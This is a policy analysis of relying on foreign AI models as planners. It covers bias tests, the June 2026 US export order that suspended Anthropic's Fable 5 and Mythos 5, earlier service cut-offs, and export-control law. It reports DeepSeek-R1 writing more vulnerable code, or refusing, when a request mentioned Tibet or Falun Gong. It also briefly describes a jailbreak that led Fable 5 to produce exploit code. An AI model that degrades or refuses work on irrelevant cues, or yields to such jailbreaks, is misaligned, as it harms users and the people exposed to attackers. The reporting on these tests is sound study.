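Running such a model domestically may not remove its bias. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. This counts against the suggestion in *Thomson* that a model's foreign origin hardly matters after a few rounds of further training. The agency's evidence again concerns information chatbots give users, so it does not settle whether the models' plans would be biased.

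Code is closer to action than prose is. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model released that January and now superseded. When the request had no political content, 19 per cent of the code the model wrote had serious vulnerabilities. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location should not have affected how the program worked. The model refused to write code in about 45 per cent of cases when the request mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

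CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it has an interest in such findings. It suggested that training a model to follow the party's political line might have worsened its behaviour on related subjects as a side effect, and did not claim to have found deliberate sabotage. The cause matters less to an executor than the fact that an irrelevant detail in the request changed the quality of the work. A fuel agency would not notice this if it tested the planner only on neutral examples.

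Foreign-policy advice is closer still to planning. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* benchmark, also from 2025. The models recommended what a country should do, for example whether to escalate a dispute or intervene in a conflict. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. So did two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which means the models did not divide by country.

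All seven models did, however, treat countries somewhat differently, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This difference appeared in American models as well as the Chinese one. The benchmark cannot show whether any developer intended it, and newer models have since replaced all seven. The models also chose among options that the researchers had written, so the test does not show which options they would have left out of their own plans.

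The fuel agency could adapt both methods to its own planner. It could submit the same shortage several times, swap the names of two regions while keeping their stocks, roads and needs the same, and compare the allocations. If the region called North consistently receives more fuel than an identical region called South, the name is influencing the plan. The agency could detect this bias without knowing who, if anyone, intended it.

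## What happens when the planner is withdrawn?

In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to Anthropic's strongest models within hours, for reasons unrelated to the models' performance. Anthropic had released them three days earlier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

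### Eighteen days without the strongest model

Both models came out on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers soon disputed whether the department had this power.

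The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available. Customers lost the strongest planner but could still use weaker ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

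On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations. There were more than 100 of them, all in the United States, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 18 full days offline. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

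### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, on Fable 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order.

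Administration officials said that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic did not take it seriously enough. A senior official described a loss of trust in the company, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

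Anthropic's side disputes both points. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix a problem. Another person close to the company, quoted by the Miami Herald, said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic also tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

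The technical claim is easier to check than the rival accounts of the phone calls, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test on the models Anthropic named. If Anthropic is right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But its test covers only one technique and does not address the government's separate concern, reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

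Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, but he did not explain which change had mattered.

### What users lost

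Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, has given the most detailed public account of the harm. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company calling the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion has a reason to use strong words because it is asking a court to cancel the order, and it had used Fable 5 for at most three days before losing it.

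Reports from Britain call for the same caution. According to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly found their tools disabled, but the article names none of them. Few hospitals can have come to depend on a new model in three days, and any that had could have gone back to the model they used the week before. The June order is good evidence of how quickly a planner can be withdrawn, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a country that lost one after years of relying on it.

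Mythos 5 was harder to replace because Anthropic's remaining general-purpose models were less capable at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Shin (2026) reported in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership in jeopardy* that South Korean agencies and companies had also just joined Project Glasswing. The EU had a partial substitute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it also came from an American company.

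Fable 5 was also a slightly different planner when it returned. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance and of refusals to answer basic biology questions. A customer that had approved Fable 5 on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July.

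The harm to the fuel agency from a sudden withdrawal would depend partly on where it had separated planning from acting. If it had a complete plan, it could keep dispatching trucks until the plan went out of date. If it received one request at a time, it might have emptied a northern depot to supply the hospitals before the planner requested the delivery to refill it. Another model could take over, but it would need a record of what the first had done and planned to do next.

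### What governments did

Britain asked Washington for an exemption that weekend. TNW reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026).

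In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, says that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong for buyers not to diversify afterwards. In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, the shutdown prompted proposals for a five-billion-dollar national AI fund, according to TNW's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

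Anthropic and the US government held daily talks before access returned, and outsiders had little idea how long these would take. On 18 June, the office of US Rep. Liccardo asked the Commerce Department who could restore access, by what criteria and when (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Foreign users needed the same answers to decide whether to wait or find another planner.

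Several French politicians treated the order as proof that the United States could cut Europe off. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* rejects this interpretation and treats the case as a security problem that needed better governance. The facts partly support both interpretations. The order covered two models for less than three weeks, and Americans lost access too. But Lutnick wrote it to exclude foreigners, and the first organisations to regain access were all American.

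### Earlier withdrawals

Three disputes from 2025, all involving Microsoft, show that a government is not always the one that decides.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the work of the International Criminal Court, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that disconnected the sanctioned official. So the US government decided to impose the sanctions, and the disagreement is about how Microsoft and the court carried them out. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, can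 no longer use American digital services because of the sanctions on him.

Nayara Energy, an Indian company about 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs an oil refinery and thousands of filling stations. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off its email and other services in response. Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on its own interpretation of the sanctions and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, before the court had ruled, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. The law behind the cut-off was European, although the customer was Indian and the supplier American.

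In the Israeli case Microsoft acted on its own rules. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in September disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands. A customer that has warning and an alternative can therefore soften the effect of a withdrawal.

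The June order combines features of these cases. A state decided that foreigners must lose access, but Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from the rest in time. It publicly disagreed with the government's reasons but complied. No court decided in any of the four cases whether the customer kept the service. Good conduct would not have protected an executor, except perhaps in the Israeli case. Users of Fable 5 lost access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, regardless of how they used the model.

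### Why a planner is slow to replace

During the cut-off, Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff within days. Email works much the same way with any provider. A planner is harder to replace because the customer has usually adapted much of its own work to one particular model.

Changing the connection is the easy part. The agency changes the name of the model in its settings and perhaps the format of its requests, though finding every reference to the old model takes some searching. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* suggested that companies check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to the disabled models.

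The agency's prompts may also work less well with a replacement planner, because staff usually refine a planner's instructions by trial and error until one model follows them well. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that trivial changes to the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The formats that suited one model were a poor guide to those that suited another. The model with the 76-point change was small and is now very old, so the effect is probably weaker today, but the agency would still have to check its prompts. It would also have to check its tool descriptions, especially if it uses Anthropic's ready-made ones.

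The agency also designed its tests and corrections for the old planner. If it has learned to subtract ten truckloads from that planner's biased recommendations and keeps doing so with an unbiased planner, it will send ten too few. Some of the new planner's errors will appear only in unusual conditions, such as a port strike in winter.

Staff also adapt their checks to the planner they work with. A duty officer who knows that the old planner tends to leave out ferry timetables checks every delivery to the islands. The new planner may handle ferries correctly but overload small bridges, which nobody has been checking. For a while, the same officer with the same rules will catch fewer mistakes, so switching planners lowers *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model.

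Finally, someone may have to approve the replacement. A security review or procurement contract often covers a named product, so an agency can't assume that its approval of one model extends to another. Getting approval can take longer than all the technical work.

Little public data exists on how long this takes, but official deadlines give some idea. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. He gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, though a determined office might finish sooner. The same government gave foreign users of Fable 5 no time to make the change.

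Many companies had not prepared for a withdrawal. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, says that before June almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. The article also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, in which 43 per cent of British organisations said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. That choice is reasonable if a cut-off is unlikely, but it leaves many organisations without a tested replacement when one happens.

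### Wait or switch?

On 12 June nobody outside the talks could know whether Fable 5 would be unavailable for a day or permanently. Computer scientists study decisions under this kind of uncertainty as the "ski rental problem", in which a skier must decide whether to keep renting skis or buy a pair without knowing how long the season will last.

Suppose that working with a weaker planner costs the fuel agency 10,000 euros a day in wasted fuel, and that moving to an equally good planner from another supplier would cost 300,000 euros. If the agency knew that the outage would last *T* days, its lowest possible cost in euros would be

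min(10,000*T*, 300,000).

If the agency knew how long the outage would last, it would wait out any outage shorter than 30 days and switch at once in a longer one. Without knowing, it can wait 30 days and then switch, which never costs more than twice the lowest possible amount. In the worst case, the old planner comes back just after the agency has paid for the new one, and the agency has spent 600,000 euros when 300,000 would have been enough.

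The June outage would have cost this agency 180,000 euros under the waiting rule, compared with 300,000 if it had switched on the first day. The example assumes the agency can switch as soon as it decides to. If approval takes two months, an agency that waits 30 days before seeking it will spend 90 days with the weaker planner. It might do better to seek approval immediately and decide later whether to use the new planner.

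How much users lose day to day depends on how much better the withdrawn planner was than the best one they can still use. Most users of Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8, so their loss was probably modest. If the order had covered every Claude model, many would have had to switch suppliers to have any planner.

### Influence without a cut-off

A supplier's government can gain influence from the mere possibility of withdrawal. Suppose it asks the fuel agency's government for a concession that would cost 4 million euros, perhaps a change to a tax on American technology companies. Losing the planner would cost 20 million. The agency's government should concede if

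*c* < *qL*,

where *c* is the cost of the concession, *L* the loss from a withdrawal and *q* the probability that refusing leads to one. If *q* is 10 per cent, the expected loss from refusing is 2 million, so the government refuses. If *q* rises to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 6 million and conceding becomes cheaper. Nobody has switched anything off.

An actual withdrawal raises everyone's estimate of *q*, as Warner's remark suggests the June order did, but it also makes a backup more attractive. Suppose a backup planner costs 2 million euros and would reduce the loss from 20 million to 5 million. When *q* is 10 per cent, buying it and refusing costs 2.5 million on average, which is more than refusing without it. When *q* is 30 per cent, buying it and refusing costs 3.5 million on average, which is less than conceding, so the government buys the backup and the threat no longer works.

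The possibility that the United States might deny others the GPS signal was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises Woodward and Rogoyski's paper. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that unilateral control of AI might similarly push allies to reduce their dependence later, even if it increased American leverage in the short term. Most states cannot afford to build a rival frontier model, however, so that leverage may last a long time.

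The threat remained after the June order ended. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After he withdrew the controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports.

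The clearest signs of influence so far come from AI companies. Anthropic promised early access, staff and computing power during the talks that ended the controls. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, reportedly at the government's request. It may have agreed for its own reasons, since it was already working with officials on a process for releasing new models. But its main competitor had lost two products to a government order two weeks earlier, and OpenAI must have known that refusing could hurt its business.

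The evidence of influence over foreign governments is weaker. The EU and several European states joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June while the restrictions were still in force. They may have been responding to American pressure, but they also had their own reasons to want secure supplies of chips and minerals. A Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". If the threat does affect governments, it may do so by leading officials to quietly drop proposals, which is hard to measure.

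Access can also narrow without any order. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic has not publicly explained why, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist to suit the administration. One case is not enough to establish this, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before.

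A backup weakens the threat of withdrawal only if the same government cannot withdraw the backup too. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models at home. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if it asked its allies to do the same, it could control both a country's main planner and its backup.

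## What do export controls restrict: the model, access to it or its plans?

The June order was an export control, a rule that requires government permission before certain goods, software or know-how go to foreigners. Export law developed to control things that cross a border. When the fuel agency uses a hosted planner, the model stays on the provider's machines, and only the agency's requests and the model's replies cross the border. Whether a government can use export law to cut off access to the planner therefore depends on what it can treat as the export.

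Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that export controls could target a model's weights, its outputs, or any access to the running model. The weights fit export law most easily because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would not affect the fuel agency. It would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees, who may include the researchers needed to fix whatever worries the government.

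A control on outputs would restrict some of what the model writes. The agency would still get its diesel allocations, but it might not get working code for breaking into a pipeline's control system. A control on access is much broader, because the agency would lose the allocations too, even though a list of fuel deliveries to hospitals is no use as a weapon.

### American law before June 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

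An export can take place without anything leaving the country. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, it has exported the code to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

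The rule depends on what "release" means. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, BIS has traditionally used the word to mean the transfer of something that reveals the technology, above all source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one either.

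BIS had also treated the remote use of software as outside its controls. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that a company is not exporting anything when it gives customers remote access to cloud software without transferring technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

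BIS can impose a new restriction without writing a general rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

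The Biden administration added some model weights to the export control list in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, his department was therefore not enforcing any listed control on model weights, and its published guidance suggested that customers could use hosted software freely.

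### Was access to Fable 5 an export?

In his letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses he meant to prevent, and the licence requirement also applied to people with no connection to military intelligence, such as a Norwegian accountant.

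The Harvard Law Review essay concentrates on a more basic problem, which is whether Anthropic released anything to users at all. Fable 5 users sent prompts over the internet and received answers, but never the weights, the source code or a description of the architecture. Under the traditional meaning of "release", Anthropic had released nothing. If so, the Commerce Department had no authority to stop foreigners inside the United States from using the model. The three advisory opinions support the same conclusion for users abroad, such as the fuel agency.

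Anthropic's foreign employees are a harder case because, as the essay accepts, giving someone direct access to the weights is probably a release. The same order could therefore have been lawful as applied to a foreign engineer who worked on Fable 5's weights but unlawful as applied to a foreign ministry that sent the model questions.

The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may eventually transfer much of what the weights contain this way. Anthropic would find this argument hard to dismiss, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities through distillation.

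The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly cannot read. With a lot of effort, an expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Even so, the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Under the law, the risk that someone will reconstruct the source code does not count as a release, and the essay argues that there is no good reason to treat the risk of distillation differently.

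This is a good legal argument, though it would weaken if distillation became much easier than reverse engineering. The government's argument also does not fully justify the June order. A rival laboratory would learn very little from the answers to a few hundred questions about diesel depots. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers, but it does not explain why a foreign student should need a licence to ask one question.

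The government would also have had to show that the model itself is "technology". Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time the department had controlled an AI model rather than its weights or source code. It also notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item the models were necessary for. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording has been there since at least 1996, long before AI models like Fable 5 existed.

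Anthropic had another possible defence, an exemption for software already widely disseminated. The essay calls it plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because if users of a hosted model never receive the model, it is difficult to claim that it has been disseminated to them. A lawyer could still make both arguments and let the court choose.

### Can a plan be controlled technology?

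Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer explaining how to carry out such an attack may therefore be controlled technology. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory does not require stretching the meaning of "release".

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this theory. It mainly argues that the law defines controlled information by what it is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on arms-export rules, tested models from four leading American developers. Every model answered straightforward questions, without any jailbreak, with information that would probably count as controlled military data in at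 least one category of weapon or equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests show that a model can produce controlled data, but not how reliable or common that data is.

Published information is generally exempt, and much of what a model writes repeats public sources. The article gives three reasons why the exemption would not always apply: a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no single source contained, some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for published information, and a reply to one user is not a publication. The article also concludes that the exporter would normally be the company that developed and deployed the model. That company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

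In principle, this theory would pose little risk to the fuel agency, because nobody needs a schedule of diesel deliveries to build or operate a controlled item. The risk would be greater if the agency's security team asked the same model to find weaknesses in the software that runs the depots and to demonstrate how an attacker could use them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 for this kind of defensive work, and its answers to such requests are the most likely to count as controlled.

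The theory does not fully justify the June order, because the letter restricted the two models and did not mention particular outputs. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has yet requested amount at most to potential access. Rozenshtein himself thinks concern about certain outputs could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block those outputs. The company and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

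A rule about outputs comes closest to what governments fear, but it is very hard to apply. Experts can need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the answer also depends on who receives it. In an example from the Just Security article on outputs, someone could send a document to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, but giving it to a South African in the United States might be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be forbidden. A model provider has to answer in seconds and often cannot verify who is asking, so a cautious provider might block whole subjects or countries. The fuel agency could then lose its planner even though every plan it wanted was lawful to send.

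American sanctions law deals with services more directly. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services, so a sanctioned customer can lose access to hosted software without any dispute over whether something was released. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this probably would not have saved the June order. Sanctions rest on a different statute, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a model's written answers arguably qualify.

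Legion, a legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order went beyond the export-control statute. Legion also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials. It dropped the case after foreign users regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

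The government has not given up its theory that giving access to a model can be an export. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports of Mythos 5, "including deemed exports", to approved organisations and their foreign employees. This exemption implies that giving them access would otherwise have been an export. On the arguments published so far, the essay has the better interpretation of the regulations. That was little help to users in June, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court would have taken much longer.

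### American rules since June

Congress was already considering a bill that would close the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate then referred it to its banking committee, but it had not become law by June, when Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed 13 January as the date of the last action.

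Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked authority over remote access, since Congress would not need to grant a power the bureau already had. The bill's Senate sponsors made a narrower statement. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) says the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access, so the bill could be read as only clarifying the law. Even if it passed, BIS would still have to establish that a particular model was an item under its jurisdiction.

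In November BIS issued a rule on a different kind of remote access, to chips and servers, although its announcement, BIS (2026), refers to "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The rule is meant to prevent companies in China that cannot import advanced American chips from renting them in data centres in other countries.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain firms. These are firms that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision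 of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022.

The rule regulates the movement of the chip, and the remote customer's later use decides whether the exporter needs a licence. BIS therefore did not have to claim that the customer had received an export. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

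This rule does not directly affect a ministry that asks an American model for a plan, but it may do so indirectly. If the fuel agency's planner came from a Chinese company that rented American chips in a third country, the company might lose much of the computing power behind the service. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. A Brazilian ministry seeking chips to run its own planner could therefore face a licensing delay that an American company building a data centre in Brazil would avoid. This makes it slightly harder to host a model domestically and slightly easier to rent one.

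The same rule formally removed the classification for model weights. The United States now has detailed controls on the chips that run models, but no listed control specifically for the weights. It also claims that it can control access to models, but this claim is untested.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 also established a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. The government can review certain frontier models for up to 30 days, mainly for advanced hacking abilities, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

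The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is an advocacy organisation that strongly opposes the administration. Its main evidence is the sequence of events. Ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, although no published rule had required the company to wait.

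Adam Conner, who wrote the centre's analysis, followed it in October with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It lists as unresolved which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to a foreign executor. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the executive order gives the US government a preview before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for including a model is classified. If the framework also limits sharing, a foreign ministry could lose the chance to test its next planner before release and be unable to read the rule that prevented it. Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, but no public evidence connects that to the framework.

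### China's draft of 16 October

China's government has proposed a clearer boundary than the American one. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The draft adds 40 technologies, including 23 AI technologies in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

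A ministry spokesperson explained how the draft would apply to Chinese companies that sell models abroad. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported the explanation for the state news agency Xinhua. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model in the restricted category, the answer depends on how the foreign customer uses it:

| Arrangement | Treatment under the draft |
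|---|---|
| Use through an API (a connection between programs), an app, a website or online software | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| The model runs abroad on the Chinese company's own cloud | Export, but an automatic licence is available |
| The model runs abroad on other local servers | Export, and the company needs a licence |

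The draft does not cover technology that is already public, such as technology a developer has open-sourced. A company that wants to open-source a listed AI technology can get an automatic licence. These terms are milder than some reports had suggested. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarised July press reports that regulators had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting overseas customers use the models.

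The draft treats some agents more strictly. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the list of prohibited exports includes high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence, core government work and similarly sensitive uses. The list also includes models that provide services after training on China's "core data".

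Whether an agent falls into this category depends on its purpose and performance. A general model would not fall into it merely because a customer asks it to plan fuel deliveries. A specialised agent for managing a national fuel network might. However, the wording seems to refer to China's own sensitive systems, and it is unclear how officials would apply it to an agent built for another country. The spokesperson's assurance about API and app access referred to restricted models and may not extend to anything on the prohibited list.

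The draft is not yet in force. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had announced no final version by early December 2026. But one part already applies. Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The government learns from these registrations which foreign organisations want which technologies, although registration is not a licence.

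### Does free access leave the planner under foreign power?

A rule that restricts custody of a model but not access to it lets foreign users start using the best planner without a licence. It may also keep the planner within reach of its home government, because the provider holds the weights and must obey orders from its own state. That state can have the service stopped, but it cannot easily recall a copy on the customer's machines. Unrestricted access also encourages the customer to build its work around the planner. In the earlier formula for threats, the expected loss from refusing a demand was *qL*, where *q* is the chance of a withdrawal and *L* is the resulting loss. The home government strongly influences *q*, and *L* grows as the customer comes to depend on the service.

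China's draft fits this argument quite well. It is most lenient towards arrangements in which a Chinese company keeps the model, including on its own cloud abroad. The spokesperson described the risks of using such a cloud as relatively controllable. A data centre like this might be a kilometre from the fuel agency's office and still depend on orders from China. The host country's courts and police would have some power over the machines, but the agency would not have the model's weights.

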